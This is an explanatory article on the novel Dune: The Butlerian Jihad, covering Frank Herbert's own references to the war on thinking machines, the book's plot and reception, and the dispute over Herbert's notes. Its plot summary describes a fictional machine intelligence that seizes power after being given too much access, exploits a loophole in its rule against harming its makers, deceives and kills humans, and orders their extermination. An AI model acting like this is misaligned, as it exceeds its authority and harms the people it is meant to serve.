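# Dune: The Butlerian Jihad (2002) and the war on thinking machines in arguments about AI

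## The ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novels

*Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*, a science fiction novel that Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson published in 2002, tells the story of a human revolt against Omnius, a networked machine intelligence that rules most inhabited worlds. Brian's father, Frank Herbert, had already referred to the war in the six Dune novels he published between 1965 and 1985 (the original novels), chiefly to explain why people who can travel between the stars have no computers. He never narrated it, and everything he wrote about it would fill only a few pages. People who now invoke a "Butlerian Jihad" in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes mean Frank Herbert's account and sometimes the 2002 novel's, and the two differ on who was to blame.

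*Dune*, the first of the original novels, takes place more than twenty thousand years from now in the Imperium, an empire of noble houses under a hereditary emperor. Its hero, Paul Atreides, is a duke's son whose family takes over the desert planet Arrakis. Arrakis is the only source of melange, or "the spice", a drug that prolongs life and lets some users see a little way into the future. Rivals kill the duke, and Paul becomes leader of the desert people and seizes the throne. A religious commandment forbids thinking machines, Herbert's term for computers and robots that do the work of a human mind: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The commandment dates from the Butlerian Jihad, also called the Great Revolt, a religious crusade in which humans destroyed their thinking machines. By the novel's calendar, the crusade ended about 10,300 years before the story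 opens.

### The passages on the war

The fullest explanation of the ban in *Dune*, the first novel, comes in its opening pages. A Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women who train mind and body and meddle in politics, has just put Paul through an ordeal of pain to find out whether he can master his animal impulses. When he asks why her order tests people this way, she answers that it is to set them free. She tells him that men once handed their thinking to machines, hoping this would free them, and were enslaved by other humans instead: "But that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them."

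Paul replies with the commandment, though his version forbids the likeness of "a man's mind"; the wording with "a human mind" comes from the glossary at the back of the book. The Reverend Mother tells him that scripture should have banned a machine made "to counterfeit a human mind". She does not explain the change, but a counterfeit passes for the original and takes its place, which a harmless likeness does not. She adds that the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop.

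A few pages later the novel's villain, Baron Harkonnen, loses patience with Piter de Vries, his Mentat (a person trained to calculate and reason in place of a banned computer). The Baron muses that the ancients with their thinking machines may have had the right idea. Piter snarls that those machines were toys compared to him. Neither man talks as if machines had once ruled the human race, but this is weak evidence, because both are schemers bantering ten thousand years after the event and Piter has his professional pride to defend.

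Herbert adds two more accounts of the war in the appendices. An essay on religion describes two generations of chaos in which the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and raised a new principle, "Man may not be replaced." Afterwards, the leaders of religions whose followers had shed the blood of billions hesitantly began to meet. The glossary dates the war from 201 to 108 B.G. (before the Spacing Guild, the shipping monopoly whose rise begins the imperial calendar), a span of ninety-three years, and defines it as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". The phrase "conscious robots" is the hardest in the original novels to reconcile with the view that the war concerned only tools and their owners.

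The later novels add brief details about the Jihad. *Dune notes*, an online commentary on the series, collects most of them but does not name the novels they come from. The order of publication matters because Herbert's emphasis shifts. In *Children of Dune* (1976), Paul's son Leto II, who carries the memories of his ancestors, relives a moment of the crusade and hears a preacher declare that humans must set their own guidelines because machines cannot do it for them. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto, now a tyrant thousands of years old, says the target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He explains that humans had set the machines to usurp their sense of beauty and the selfhood out of which they make living judgments. In the same novel, a young rebel, Siona, accuses him of defying the Jihad by using a machine from Ix, a planet of engineers. He answers that such machines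 are dangerous because they increase the number of things people can do without thinking, a reply that orinoco picks out as a favourite quotation in *Things we do without thinking*.

Finally, in *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), Odrade, the head of the Bene Gesserit, realises that she has touched on the force that powered the Butlerian Jihad, "mob motivation". She is thinking of the people who rose up, and does not specify what the machines had done to them. The emphasis therefore moves from human masters in 1965 to a habit of mind in 1981 and the crowd in 1985.

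### Owners, habits and robots

These passages best support the reading that the danger was dependence on machines and rule by whoever owned them. The Reverend Mother says this almost outright. Leto's version is less political, but in his account too humans assign the machines their work. Both speakers can look back through their ancestors' memories, though she can see only the women's, so their agreement on this point is some evidence for it. However, her order owes much of its power to the ban. Kennedy (2021), in *The Softer Side of Dune*, similarly describes the war as the time "when machines were used to enslave humankind", which implies that someone was using them.

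Herbert's writing outside the novels supports the same reading. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a 1981 critical study, reprints part of a 1968 newspaper article in which Herbert pretended to look back from 2068 on a popular revolt against computer control. In that imagined history, people had used the records of a national data centre to persecute anyone whose views departed from the majority's, and the rebels destroyed most computers and erased their data. The computers had no desires of their own. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a later book about computers for the general reader, Herbert dismissed the idea that computer intelligence would one day defeat human intelligence as "good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen". This remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because a novelist can write about something he thinks impossible, and Herbert conceded that the idea makes good drama.

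*Dune notes* goes further and argues that the original novels rule out a machine tyrant. Its cleverest argument concerns Paul's sister Alia, who also has ancestral memory. In *Children of Dune* she tires of her Mentat husband and longs for a compliant machine instead, because "You could never distrust a machine." If a machine had enslaved humanity, the argument goes, she would remember it and could not think this, so no machine did. But in that novel the remembered personality of Baron Harkonnen is taking possession of her mind. He wished for thinking machines in *Dune*, so Alia's longing may be his.

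The commentary also cites as proof a line in *Dune Messiah* (1969) about things "guided by an artificial intelligence". The passage is about fencing machines, which nobles keep as costly toys, and the more natural reading is that computer brains once guided these machines. The commentary instead takes the line to describe mankind before the war, and finds "guided" far too mild a word for people in slave pens. If the machines were guided this way, the line is evidence for robots, though only for ones that fenced with aristocrats. Herbert also says that an air of aristocratic vice still clings to the machines, which fits a story about the privileges of owners well.

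The entry's mention of "conscious robots" shows that Herbert's vanished world contained machines with some kind of mind, or that its heirs believed it had. A crusade against conscious beings is different from smashing looms. Still, the entry mentions no robot army or robot ruler, and a slave-owning class could have owned conscious robots as easily as adding machines. Herbert did write about murderous machines elsewhere. In *God Emperor of Dune*, Siona has a vision of people cowering in burrows while seeking machines close in from every side. Herbert placed that horror in a future that Leto's tyranny exists to prevent, and wrote nothing like it about the Jihad. The vision is nonetheless evidence against any claim that he thought machines dangerous only in the hands of bad owners.

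The passages are too few to prove that no machine ever ruled. A later writer who wanted a machine emperor could add one, but would have to explain away the Reverend Mother's phrase about other men.

### What took the place of computers

Herbert spent far more pages on the consequences of the ban than on the war. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune* (*Science Fiction Studies*), treats the war as the key to understanding the whole Imperium. In his account, the war brought technology to "a specialized and codified halt". People used only machines on a permitted list, and the knowledge that survived passed into closed organizations that trained people to do what computers had done.

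Mentats are the clearest example of people replacing the banned machines. They store large amounts of data and calculate probabilities from past performance, though O'Reilly observes that they rely partly on intuition, like untaught prodigies who cannot explain how they reach an answer. The Spacing Guild teaches its navigators higher mathematics and doses them with melange, which gives them just enough foresight to steer a ship safely between stars. The Bene Gesserit refuse to let instruments replace their own perception, and O'Reilly contrasts them with a modern patient who trusts the thermometer over his own discomfort.

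Replacing thinking machines with specially trained people has harmful consequences. Because navigators need the drug, travel and trade across the Imperium depend on the single planet that yields it, and the Guild can use its control of transport to coerce everyone else. The Bene Gesserit use their abilities to run a secret programme that treats noble families as breeding stock. Although the law forbids machines in the likeness of men, the Baron treats his Mentat, Piter, as a machine. He presents Piter to his nephew as "it", calls the human body a serious drawback in such a device, and orders him to function.

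DiTommaso argues that once trained people replace equipment, a person's worth depends on the quality of their training, and feudal rank decides who gets it. Nobles therefore outclass their soldiers, who outclass the peasantry. The Imperium's maxim is "a place for every man and every man in his place." He finds that, as a result, the great powers are strangely ignorant of one another and their bloodlines are kept separate, and that the human race stagnates until Paul's holy war breaks up the system. Readers who admire the commandment seldom dwell on this hierarchy, in which nearly everyone still has a master ten thousand years after the revolt overthrew men who ruled through machines.

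Critics disagree about how much of this the ban caused. David Miller had credited the Jihad with creating almost every major institution of the Imperium. DiTommaso objects that the Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses, already had two thousand years of recorded meetings when the war was barely over, and he suspects that the empire itself may be older than the ruling dynasty. The return of the sword owes as much to personal force shields, which stop fast projectiles and explode when a laser strikes them, as to any distrust of machinery. Kennedy explains the whole arrangement more practically, arguing that a past full of dangerous machines let Herbert write about the development of human minds and bodies, and made people like the Mentats seem natural.

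The ban also has exceptions, and some people break it. Herbert's glossary lists the servok, a clockwork device for simple tasks, as permitted, and names two planets, Ix and Richese, whose machine industries survived the war largely intact. By *God Emperor of Dune*, the Ixians are supplying forbidden devices to the emperor, who also heads the state religion.

### Samuel Butler and the name

Herbert never explains in the original novels why the Jihad is "Butlerian". The name is usually traced to Samuel Butler, the English novelist. In June 1863, while living in New Zealand, Butler sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. In it he applied the theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines were developing far faster than any animal had, that people already spent their lives tending them, and that machines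 would in time be to humans what humans are to horses and dogs. He concluded that people should declare war on machines at once and destroy every one.

Samuel Butler reworked the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller in a hidden country. The Erewhonians once had advanced machinery, but a scholar persuaded them that machines would supplant the human race. They destroyed every kind of machine that had been in use for less than 271 years and forbade all further inventions. Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad* quotes the novel as saying that they reached this figure "after a series of compromises". The scholar grants that existing machines are harmless, but he worries about how fast they are changing and wants to act while people still can. According to a passage reproduced on a web page titled *butlerian jihad*, machines have also made man's soul what it is, and he thinks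 and feels as he does because of the work they have done on him.

Sci Phi Journal traces Herbert's inspiration to this novel. In both works, a society destroyed its thinking machines long ago and still bans new ones, and Herbert's war bears the surname of the novel's author, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the case rests on these similarities, not on any statement by Herbert. O'Reilly suggests that the idea came from the fear of computers in Herbert's own day, and he cites the 1968 article as support, though he admits that it appeared after *Dune*. The two explanations are compatible, since Herbert could have taken the name from the novel and the worry from his own time.

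If Herbert did borrow from Butler, he changed the threat. Butler's machines win by evolving, without any human directing them, whereas the Reverend Mother blames men with machines. The scholar's remark about the soul is much closer to Leto's "machine-attitude".

### Jehanne Butler

The first full account of the war appeared in 1984 in *The Dune Encyclopedia*, a large companion volume edited by Willis McNelly, a professor of English in California. Its contributors write as scholars inside Herbert's universe, and Herbert himself wrote the foreword. McNelly sketched the history of the Jihad in his notes, and a colleague wrote it up. McNelly later hoped to turn it into a novel with Herbert. DiTommaso enjoyed the book but treated it as a fan's guide, unsuitable as evidence about *Dune*.

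In this version the jihad is named after a woman, Jehanne Butler. A machine in charge of a hospital orders the abortion of her unborn child. She discovers there was no medical reason for it, and her revolt grows into the crusade. The computer makes the fatal decision by its own judgment, but it can do so only because people have given it that authority, so the culprit falls somewhere between Herbert's human masters and a machine emperor.

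Jehanne dies before the movement ends. In the encyclopedia entry excerpted in Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026), the movement loses its higher aims after her death and only destroys computers, with more success than anyone had expected, until it begins to run out of them. It leaves behind poverty, some opportunity, and a "hatred and fear of thinking machines" so deep that the encyclopedia's fictional historian, writing thousands of years later, wonders whether people have recovered from it.

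## How the 2002 novel tells the war

Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson expanded Frank Herbert's few pages of hints into a novel of more than six hundred pages. In their version, humans lose control twice, first to other humans who use machines and later to a machine. A short prologue, which the bookseller Powell's reprints online, explains how both losses came about. The main story takes place a thousand years after the second loss.

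### From comfort to conquest

The conflict begins late in the Old Empire, a human civilisation that has spread from Earth across the stars. Most people live comfortably, have few ambitions and leave everyday work to efficient machines. The machines are servile and harmless, but people gradually stop thinking for themselves. A visionary who calls himself Tlaloc tries to rouse the crowds and fails. The few misfits who listen to him decide to overthrow the government instead, and take the names of gods and heroes. They include General Agamemnon, his lover Juno, who is a gifted tactician, and a programmer called Barbarossa.

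The twenty conspirators are far too few to conquer an empire by themselves, so Barbarossa makes soldiers of the machines that serve people throughout the empire. He gives their artificial minds certain human traits, including "the ambition to conquer". The conspirators win, call themselves the Titans, divide the planets among themselves and use the altered machines to enforce their orders. Some worlds on the fringes hold out and form the League of Nobles.

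So far the story fits the Reverend Mother's explanation in *Dune* quite well, since the masters are still human. One of the 2002 novel's chapter mottoes, quoted in Potions for Muggles' blog post *Prelude to Dune* (2021), also comes close to Leto's complaint about a machine-attitude. According to the motto, humans turned over "primary decisions to mechanical servants" until they were "little more than decisionless robots" themselves. But its supposed author is one of the original conspirators, who had reason to excuse their conquest.

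### Xerxes's mistake and Barbarossa's rule

Tlaloc dies in an accident less than ten years after the victory. His death reminds Agamemnon and Juno that they will die too, and they want to rule for centuries. They have surgeons move their brains into canisters that fit different mechanical bodies, and the other surviving Titans eventually do the same. They become the first cymeks, machines with human minds. For a century the Titans govern their planets with increasingly advanced computers and robots.

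Then Xerxes, a Titan who cares mostly about pleasure, gives the AI network on his planet "too much access" because he wants more free time. The network seizes the planet and spreads to the others before the Titans can warn one another. It names itself Omnius.

The prologue is vague about what this access was and why the network took advantage of it. An early chapter, included in the preview of the Czech edition, Herbert and Anderson's *Historie Duny* (2024), partly explains this. It traces Omnius back to the computers that Barbarossa had altered, which developed into a single mind and kept some of the human ambitions he had given them. The machines therefore already had the drive to conquer when Xerxes gave them access. Both men's actions were necessary to produce Omnius, since Barbarossa's ambitious machines had served the Titans for a century before Xerxes gave them this authority. If he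 had given it to the old servile machines, the result would probably have been no worse than a badly run planet.

Barbarossa had built one precaution into the machines, a rule against harming the Titans. In *Titans*, an article on the website Book Analysis, William credits this rule with saving their lives, because it still binds Omnius after the takeover. The rule doesn't require Omnius to obey the Titans or stop it from taking their empire, and it doesn't protect other humans. Omnius keeps its former masters as closely watched servants. Dune Wiki describes them as "harmless celebrities", but they are harmless only to Omnius and go on killing other humans on its behalf.

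The rule also has a loophole, since it stops Omnius from killing a Titan but not from sending one into danger. Barbarossa defeats one of Omnius's fighting robots in an arena and asks, as his reward, for an attack on the League. Omnius agrees, and tells the robot Erasmus that a Titan might die in the fighting, which would not be a bad thing. When Erasmus points out that their programming forbids them to harm their creators directly, Omnius replies that accidents happen. Barbarossa dies in the war that follows, when a sorceress on the human side releases a mental shock wave.

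### How Omnius rules

Omnius is a group of nearly identical programs, with one copy on each conquered planet. Ships carry updates between the copies to share what each has learned, which is why the machines' territory is called the Synchronized Worlds. Updates travel slowly, and according to Dune Wiki, the copies develop small differences. The Omnius on Earth tolerates Erasmus's experiments, while the one on the planet Corrin has little patience for them. The copy on Giedi Prime sends out probes to found new machine colonies, and no other copy ever learns of it.

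Omnius watches its subjects through wall screens and small flying cameras. Most of its robots are little more than mobile extensions of itself, and it needs the cymeks for work that robots cannot do. In the opening battle, the League has surrounded its capital world, Salusa Secundus, with shields that destroy the circuits of any artificial mind but leave a human brain unharmed. The robot fleet has to wait outside while Agamemnon's cymeks switch off their computers and drop through. Some of these cymeks are Titans and others are "neo-cymeks", human collaborators who have given up their bodies. Xavier Harkonnen, a young officer who takes command when his superiors die, leaves most of the capital city to burn so that he can defend the shield generators. The attackers withdraw, leaving tens of thousands dead.

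Most people on the Synchronized Worlds are slaves, but a few, the trustees, hold privileged positions. One trustee, Vorian Atreides, is Agamemnon's son, conceived with frozen sperm and a slave mother. Agamemnon had killed twelve earlier sons whom he judged unworthy. Vorian helps a robot captain fly one of the update ships, the *Dream Voyager*, and believes what the machines have taught him. Another trustee, Iblis Ginjo, supervises slave labourers on Earth and is good at stirring crowds. Omnius relies on the trustees but cannot tell how far to trust them, a problem that interests Erasmus.

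### Erasmus and the wager

Erasmus is an independent robot. His mind is not synchronised with Omnius, a process that would erase his own memories and experience. Dune Wiki's *Independent robot* traces his individuality to years he spent lost in a crevasse with nothing to do but think. He still obeys Omnius but has more freedom than other robots. He wants to know what makes humans human. He collects art, practises facial expressions on a flexible metal face and wears expensive robes. His villas have gardens and galleries as well as slave pens and dissecting rooms. Omnius tolerates this because it expects him to produce a model that reliably predicts human behaviour.

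Herbert and Anderson introduce the robot Erasmus's methods in a dinner scene. A nervous cook drops a carving knife, which scratches Erasmus's leg. Erasmus picks it up, considers what to do and lays it on the table, and the cook breathes out in relief. Erasmus tells Omnius that individual humans are easy to kill but the species is harder, because humans under threat band together and become more dangerous. Sometimes, he says, it is best to surprise them. He then stabs the cook through the heart to demonstrate, and samples the blood. *Publishers Weekly* called him a thinking-machine "Hannibal Lecter". The comparison is fair, although Erasmus judges people less well than Lecter does.

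In the same conversation, Omnius says that few humans, and possibly none, are worth keeping. Erasmus dislikes the remark, mainly because without humans he would run out of test subjects.

Erasmus makes a wager with the Omnius on Earth about whether anyone can predict what humans will do. He proposes that Omnius choose some of its most loyal trustees, whom he will then try to turn against the machines. If he succeeds, he will have shown that even the best human servants are unreliable. Omnius accepts but warns that it will exterminate humans if they prove too unpredictable, so Erasmus is risking the human race on an experiment he expects to succeed.

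Erasmus plants rumours of a coming revolt. Iblis hears them and asks Eklo, a Cogitor (a philosopher whose brain lives on in a canister), whether a revolt on Earth could work. In William's summary of the war, Eklo answers that only a holy war would unite people. Iblis takes the advice and starts organising a real version of the conspiracy Erasmus had invented.

### The death of Manion Butler

Serena Butler, the daughter of the League's viceroy, is a young politician who opposes slavery. When the machines conquer Giedi Prime, a League world, she thinks the League does too little and secretly assembles a small force to help win it back. The plan works, but the machines capture her and send her to Earth as a slave in Erasmus's household. A medical examination there reveals that she is pregnant with Xavier's child. At home, Xavier and her family believe she is dead.

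Serena spends nearly two years at the villa, tending the gardens and arguing with Erasmus, her owner. According to Dune Wiki's *Serena Butler*, he tells her that they have much in common because each has an independent mind. Vorian meets her there, and her defiance fascinates him. She gives birth to a son and names him Manion after her father. Erasmus is curious about the birth, but the baby soon takes up the attention Serena used to give to their conversations. Erasmus concludes that she would be better off without children, sterilises her, and later throws Manion from a balcony in front of her.

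Erasmus believes he has removed a distraction. The cook's murder came with a lecture on how humans unite under threat, yet he does not foresee how they will react to the murder of a child. Serena attacks and destroys a guard robot. The sight sets off the revolt that Iblis has been preparing, and he leads thousands of slaves in it. Iblis kills Ajax, the most brutal of the Titans. Vorian learns of the child's murder, realises that the machines have lied to him all his life and changes sides. He escapes in the *Dream Voyager* with Serena and Iblis.

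Dune Wiki's *Manion Butler the Innocent* calls the murder pivotal to the start of the Jihad, and it does turn a local conspiracy into a mass rising. But the rumours and Iblis's preparations came before the murder, and both grew out of Erasmus's wager. Erasmus wins the bet in the sense that the trustees do turn, but he loses Earth.

Omnius carries out its threat and begins exterminating the humans on Earth. It sends an update ship to pass the order to the other Synchronized Worlds. Serena's return has enraged the League, which adopts Xavier's proposal to attack Earth with nuclear weapons. The bombardment destroys Earth's Omnius, and Vorian captures the copy aboard the update ship. The copy on Corrin becomes the leading Omnius without learning the details of the wager. Erasmus, the only robot left who knows them, keeps them to himself.

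The bombing of Earth is the humans' first victory of the Jihad, and it leaves the planet a radioactive ruin. A character in the 2003 sequel complains that the bombs also killed everyone still alive there, and refuses to call it a victory.

### The League's slaves and the Grand Patriarch

The free humans in the novel own slaves. Potions for Muggles connects this directly to their fear of AI, because the League worlds have banned thinking machines and so depend heavily on forced labour. Slavers raid planets outside the League, and many of their captives belong to two religious peoples, the Zensunni and the Zenshiites.

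Just before the attack on Salusa Secundus, Serena asks the League's parliament to stop the slave raids and invite the unprotected planets to join the League. The delegate from Poritrin, a planet that uses slaves, interrupts to say that the League has no complex machines and so no other way to get more labour. He does not discuss paying workers. He adds, with some satisfaction, that Salusa Secundus itself used Zensunni slaves for about two centuries. Serena's father ends the quarrel by declaring that every planet makes its own laws and that the League cannot risk a civil war while Omnius threatens it. He thus treats the machine threat as a reason to leave slavery alone. Later the slaves on Poritrin revolt, and the local lord's troops defeat them. Most of the rebels receive an amnesty because they are needed for the war, but the authorities mutilate and execute their leader, Bel Moulay.

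In the original novels, trained specialists replace computers. The 2002 novel adds a cruder substitute, whose victims have little reason to celebrate the ban on thinking machines.

Iblis, a manipulator, controls the holy war. He takes the title of Grand Patriarch after the escape from Earth. Serena becomes Priestess of the Jihad and her son its first martyr, and their images appear on battle banners. Her grief is real, but Iblis decides how the movement uses it. In the 2003 sequel, he arranges attempts on her life, which give him an excuse to surround her with guards and watch her more closely. One character in that book wonders whether Serena knows about "all of the things that are done in her name".

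In the sequel, with public support for the war fading, Serena and Iblis agree that she will go to Corrin, supposedly to negotiate a truce, and provoke Omnius into killing her. Erasmus notices her smile, works out that she wants to be a martyr and halts the execution. One of her companions then kills her on Iblis's instructions, and Iblis circulates forged images of machines torturing her to death. Iblis is responsible for this atrocity, but Omnius has already given humans cause for war through a thousand years of slavery and the slaughter on Earth.

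### A ruler, a martyr and a source for the commandment

Omnius changes the reason for banning thinking machines. The Titans are the kind of danger the Reverend Mother describes, men with machines, and it might be enough to take the machines away from them or put better people in charge. Omnius has aims of its own and no owner to overthrow, and its copies can restore one another, so the rebels have to destroy the machines themselves. Humans are still partly to blame, because Omnius's ambition began as Barbarossa's programming.

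The novel also gives the war a founding martyr and a family name. Serena Butler replaces the Jehanne Butler of *The Dune Encyclopedia*. People had given the hospital computer in Jehanne's story its authority, whereas the robot Erasmus owns Serena and wants her attention back.

The League bans thinking machines before the Jihad begins, as a precaution against Omnius, but the ban becomes a religious commandment only in the last volume of the trilogy. *Dune: The Machine Crusade* (2003) follows decades of inconclusive fighting. In *Dune: The Battle of Corrin* (2004), the machines release a plague that kills billions, and the League responds with nuclear attacks on every machine world except Corrin, killing the human slaves on those worlds too. Twenty years later the League destroys Omnius on Corrin, but Omnius has already sent a signal into deep space. By then Serena's great-grandniece Rayna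 Butler, who survived the plague, leads a cult that smashes harmless devices and badly needed medical equipment along with thinking machines. The novel attributes the commandment to her.

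## Reception and the dispute over fidelity to Frank Herbert

Tor published *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* in the autumn of 2002. *Publishers Weekly* reported a $250,000 marketing campaign, including a national author tour and appearances at science fiction conventions, and expected a bestseller. The novel reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list in its second week, according to the book-cataloguing site BookWyrm. This was unsurprising, since Brian Herbert and Anderson's first three prequels had also been bestsellers and readers had been wondering about the war since 1965.

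### Reviewers and readers

The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer thought the intricate plotting and philosophical asides would have made Frank Herbert proud, and that the robot Erasmus enlivened the book "immeasurably". Pauline Finch of Bookreporter, whose review is dated 2011 but treats the novel as new, called it a worthy continuation of the series. She also found it cluttered, and so bloody that the violence stopped shocking her and became merely disgusting. She wished the book had avoided the word "jihad", which she said mainstream Islam reserves for spiritual discipline, though Frank Herbert chose the name.

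Neither review mentions the Titans, the part of the plot closest to Frank Herbert's own explanation of the war. In Finch's summary, people invented super-robots that soon outmanoeuvred them.

*The Legends Of Dune* (2002), a review on the technology news site Slashdot, praised Brian Herbert for admitting that he lacked some of the skills for the job and bringing in Anderson. A comment posted below it on 1 November called Anderson a hack. The trade press was a little less favorable the following year. *Publishers Weekly* described the sequel, *The Machine Crusade*, as "bloated but occasionally brilliant" and complained that overlong battles left too little room for better material, such as Erasmus's relationship with a human he treats as a son. Tor spent another $250,000 on marketing, including advertisements in publications for American military personnel.

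Readers have rated the novel more favourably than its reputation among fans would suggest. Nearly three quarters of its about 87,000 Goodreads ratings are four or five stars, and 4 per cent are one star. Even admirers there tend to lower expectations first. One recommends it as old-fashioned space opera for anyone who can forget about *Dune*. Another, Lyn, finds the writing inconsistent but likes the slavery plot, and remembers a scene about what difference it makes whether machines or human slave owners rule.

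The hostile reviews are longer and angrier. Matthew Williams, a novelist who admires Frank Herbert, thinks it absurd that humanity should lose billions of people over the generations and then declare a holy war over one murdered child. He also asks why the League waited so long to use its nuclear weapons. Williams confuses Agamemnon with Tlaloc, who is long dead when the main story begins, but the mistake doesn't affect either complaint. In the novel, Iblis had been preparing the revolt before the child died, which partly answers the first. A blogger who has read each of the original novels at least three times complains in *Star Wars stole from Dune; now Dune steals from Star Wars* (2026) that the book has a Luke Skywalker, a Princess Leia and an armoured father on the wrong side, but little of Frank Herbert's philosophy. The blogger concedes that it isn't boring.

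Most people who rate a Dune prequel have chosen to read one, so the ratings show that the novel pleased its intended audience. They do not measure its fidelity, because a reader can enjoy a book that misrepresents its source. Campaigns can also distort ratings. Anderson told Claire E. White in *A Conversation With Kevin J. Anderson* (2003) that fans had posted sixty one-star reviews of the first prequel, *House Atreides*, on Amazon before it was published. Amazon removed them, and he says some of the reviewers later apologised.

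Anderson also told White that sales of the original novels had at least tripled since the prequels began. He credits the prequels, although the 2000 television adaptation of *Dune* must have helped.

### The authors' account of their sources

Brian Herbert told Clayton Neuman of the television channel AMC in August 2009 that he had wanted from the beginning to go back ten thousand years and write about this war, while Anderson had wanted to write the seventh novel, which Frank Herbert had left unwritten. They compromised on books about the familiar characters. Before they began writing together, Brian spent a year compiling a concordance of his father's six novels so that he could quickly look up details such as a character's eye colour. The Butlerian Jihad's large departures from those novels are therefore unlikely to be due to carelessness.

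As Anderson tells it, Brian Herbert at first believed that his father had left no notes. A few days after Brian and Anderson planned their first trilogy, the estate's lawyer found the keys to two safe deposit boxes, which contained old disks, recipes and an outline for the seventh novel, known as "Dune 7". Later, while clearing his garage, Brian found a box marked "Dune Notes" with about 3,000 pages of character sketches, chapter mottoes and other material. The official Dune website advertises the 2002 novel as written using "Frank Herbert's own notes". Anderson has also written that Frank Herbert asked Brian to write more Dune novels with him and particularly wanted to flesh out the Jihad.

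Anderson's reading of the original novels matters as much as the notes. He told White that people in the 1960s realistically feared that computers would take over and enslave them, and that Frank Herbert built his future on this fear. His summary leaves out the "other men with machines" who, according to the Reverend Mother, did the enslaving. Anderson did not share the fear himself. He doubted that anybody still worried about a Macintosh taking over the world, and asked, "what would a robot want a human to do anyway?" The question is a good one, but odd coming from him, because he had just published a novel in which robots keep human slaves for a thousand years.

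### The dispute over the notes

Members of a fan forum hostile to the prequels collected a decade of statements by Brian Herbert and Anderson in *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*. Brian Herbert spoke of more than 1,300 pages of notes in 1999 and about 1,000 in 2009, while Anderson usually said 3,000. Anderson described the outline for the seventh novel as "full and complete". In 2006 Brian said it was "maybe two-and-a-half" pages long and called it a set of clues, but in 2009 he told Neuman it was thirty pages.

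Some of the forum's members conclude that Brian Herbert and Anderson were lying. But Anderson once posted a photograph of two disks, labelled "Dune 7 Outline" and "Dune 7 Notes", and Brian may have counted only the outline in 2006 and both in 2009. Anderson also says that the books' editors and publisher have read the outline, as has Frank Herbert's own former editor. It is unlikely that all of them joined in a hoax, though so far the public has only Anderson's word that they read it.

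In June 2002, a few months before the novel came out, Anderson said that the notes gave him and Brian Herbert a "broad-strokes outline of the epochal events" behind the Dune universe, "but none of the details". Frank Herbert's grandson Byron Merritt said in 2003 that his grandfather only hinted at this period and that the authors had plenty of leeway, but in 2004 he said that the basic history came straight from the notes. The most natural reading is that Frank Herbert left a sketch of the main events and the authors invented most of the rest. It is unclear from these statements whether Omnius was in the sketch.

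Gwern Branwen, who compiled *Dune notes*, thinks Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson have probably overstated what they found. He quotes Frank Herbert's recollection that the story of *Dune* "was all in my head" until he typed it. The quotation is weak evidence because it concerns only the first novel, and Branwen accepts that surviving drafts are notes of a sort.

The ending of *Chapterhouse: Dune* gives the sceptics a better argument. It introduces an old couple, Daniel and Marty, who appear to be Face Dancers, artificial shape-shifters who have become independent by absorbing so many other people's memories. In the sequels that Brian Herbert and Anderson published in 2006 and 2007, the couple turn out to be Omnius and Erasmus. Hachette Australia's *hunters of dune*, a publisher's page for the first sequel, says the novel uses "Frank Herbert's final outline". Either Frank Herbert planned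 to overturn the hints in his own last book, or his successors put their villains into his ending. *Dune notes* favours the latter and adds that secret papers aren't needed to explain a fanatical machine enemy, because such enemies are common in science fiction. The mismatch isn't proof, however, since novelists do plan surprises like this.

iwriteiam.nl's *Frank Herbert's seventh Dune novel* also takes the couple for Face Dancers. Elsewhere iwriteiam.nl points out that Paul and Leto could see far into the future, and should have noticed the copies of Omnius heading into deep space. The site's author admits to not having read the prequels, but proposes a fair test: the authors should print the outline as an appendix and let readers check it.

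The papers open to the public have so far shown no sign of Omnius. Schlow Library's catalogue entry for *The Road to Dune*, the main published selection, lists letters, deleted chapters and a draft film script, but no notes on the machine war. Frank Herbert's manuscripts are at California State University, Fullerton. In *The Herbert Papers*, Gunnar (2012) described a four-hour visit during which he got through three of the eight boxes on *Dune*. The earliest outline he found concerns a company of spice miners and doesn't mention sandworms. He reports nothing about the Jihad, but he didn't open the papers for the later novels. His visit also supports the novel's authors a little, because what he saw convinced him that another early outline they had described, for a story called "Spice Planet", was real.

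### McNelly's proposed prequel

Like Brian Herbert, Willis McNelly, the editor of *The Dune Encyclopedia*, hoped to write with Frank Herbert about the war. In an account that *Dune notes* reproduces, McNelly says he proposed a joint novel with a title like "Prequel to Dune: the Butlerian Jehad". He says Herbert agreed to his plot outline and a finished first chapter, and that the two often discussed the book by telephone until Herbert's death ended the project. The novel would have broadly followed the encyclopedia's story of Jehanne Butler and the hospital computer.

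McNelly admitted that he had no written notes from Frank Herbert about any of this. His claim therefore has the same weakness as Anderson's claim that Herbert wanted Brian to help him tell the story, because both depend on private conversations that Herbert can no longer confirm. Both may well be true. If McNelly's is, Herbert was willing in the 1980s to put his name to a version of the war without Omnius. That makes it less likely that he had long since settled on a machine emperor, but it doesn't show that he had rejected one.

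### Whether the original novels leave room for Omnius

Readers can compare the 2002 novel with what Frank Herbert published, even without the notes. *Dune notes* argues that Omnius both contradicts the original passages and changes their subject.

Branwen cites a line about the engineers of Ix, whose devices imitated the mind. According to the line, such imitation had "ignited the Jihad's destruction and slaughter". Branwen infers that people rebelled because such machines existed, whatever the machines had or hadn't done. He also mocks the idea that the preacher in Leto's memory, who says that humans must set their own guidelines, is addressing people whom robots are trying to exterminate. Nobody in a zombie film, he observes, rallies the survivors by announcing that zombies cannot set their guidelines for them.

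The joke is good, but preachers in wars of survival do talk about dignity and purpose as well as danger. Branwen's claim that people fighting for their lives don't need "mob motivation" is weaker, because in the 2002 novel Omnius's slaves rise in large numbers only after Iblis has spent months persuading them.

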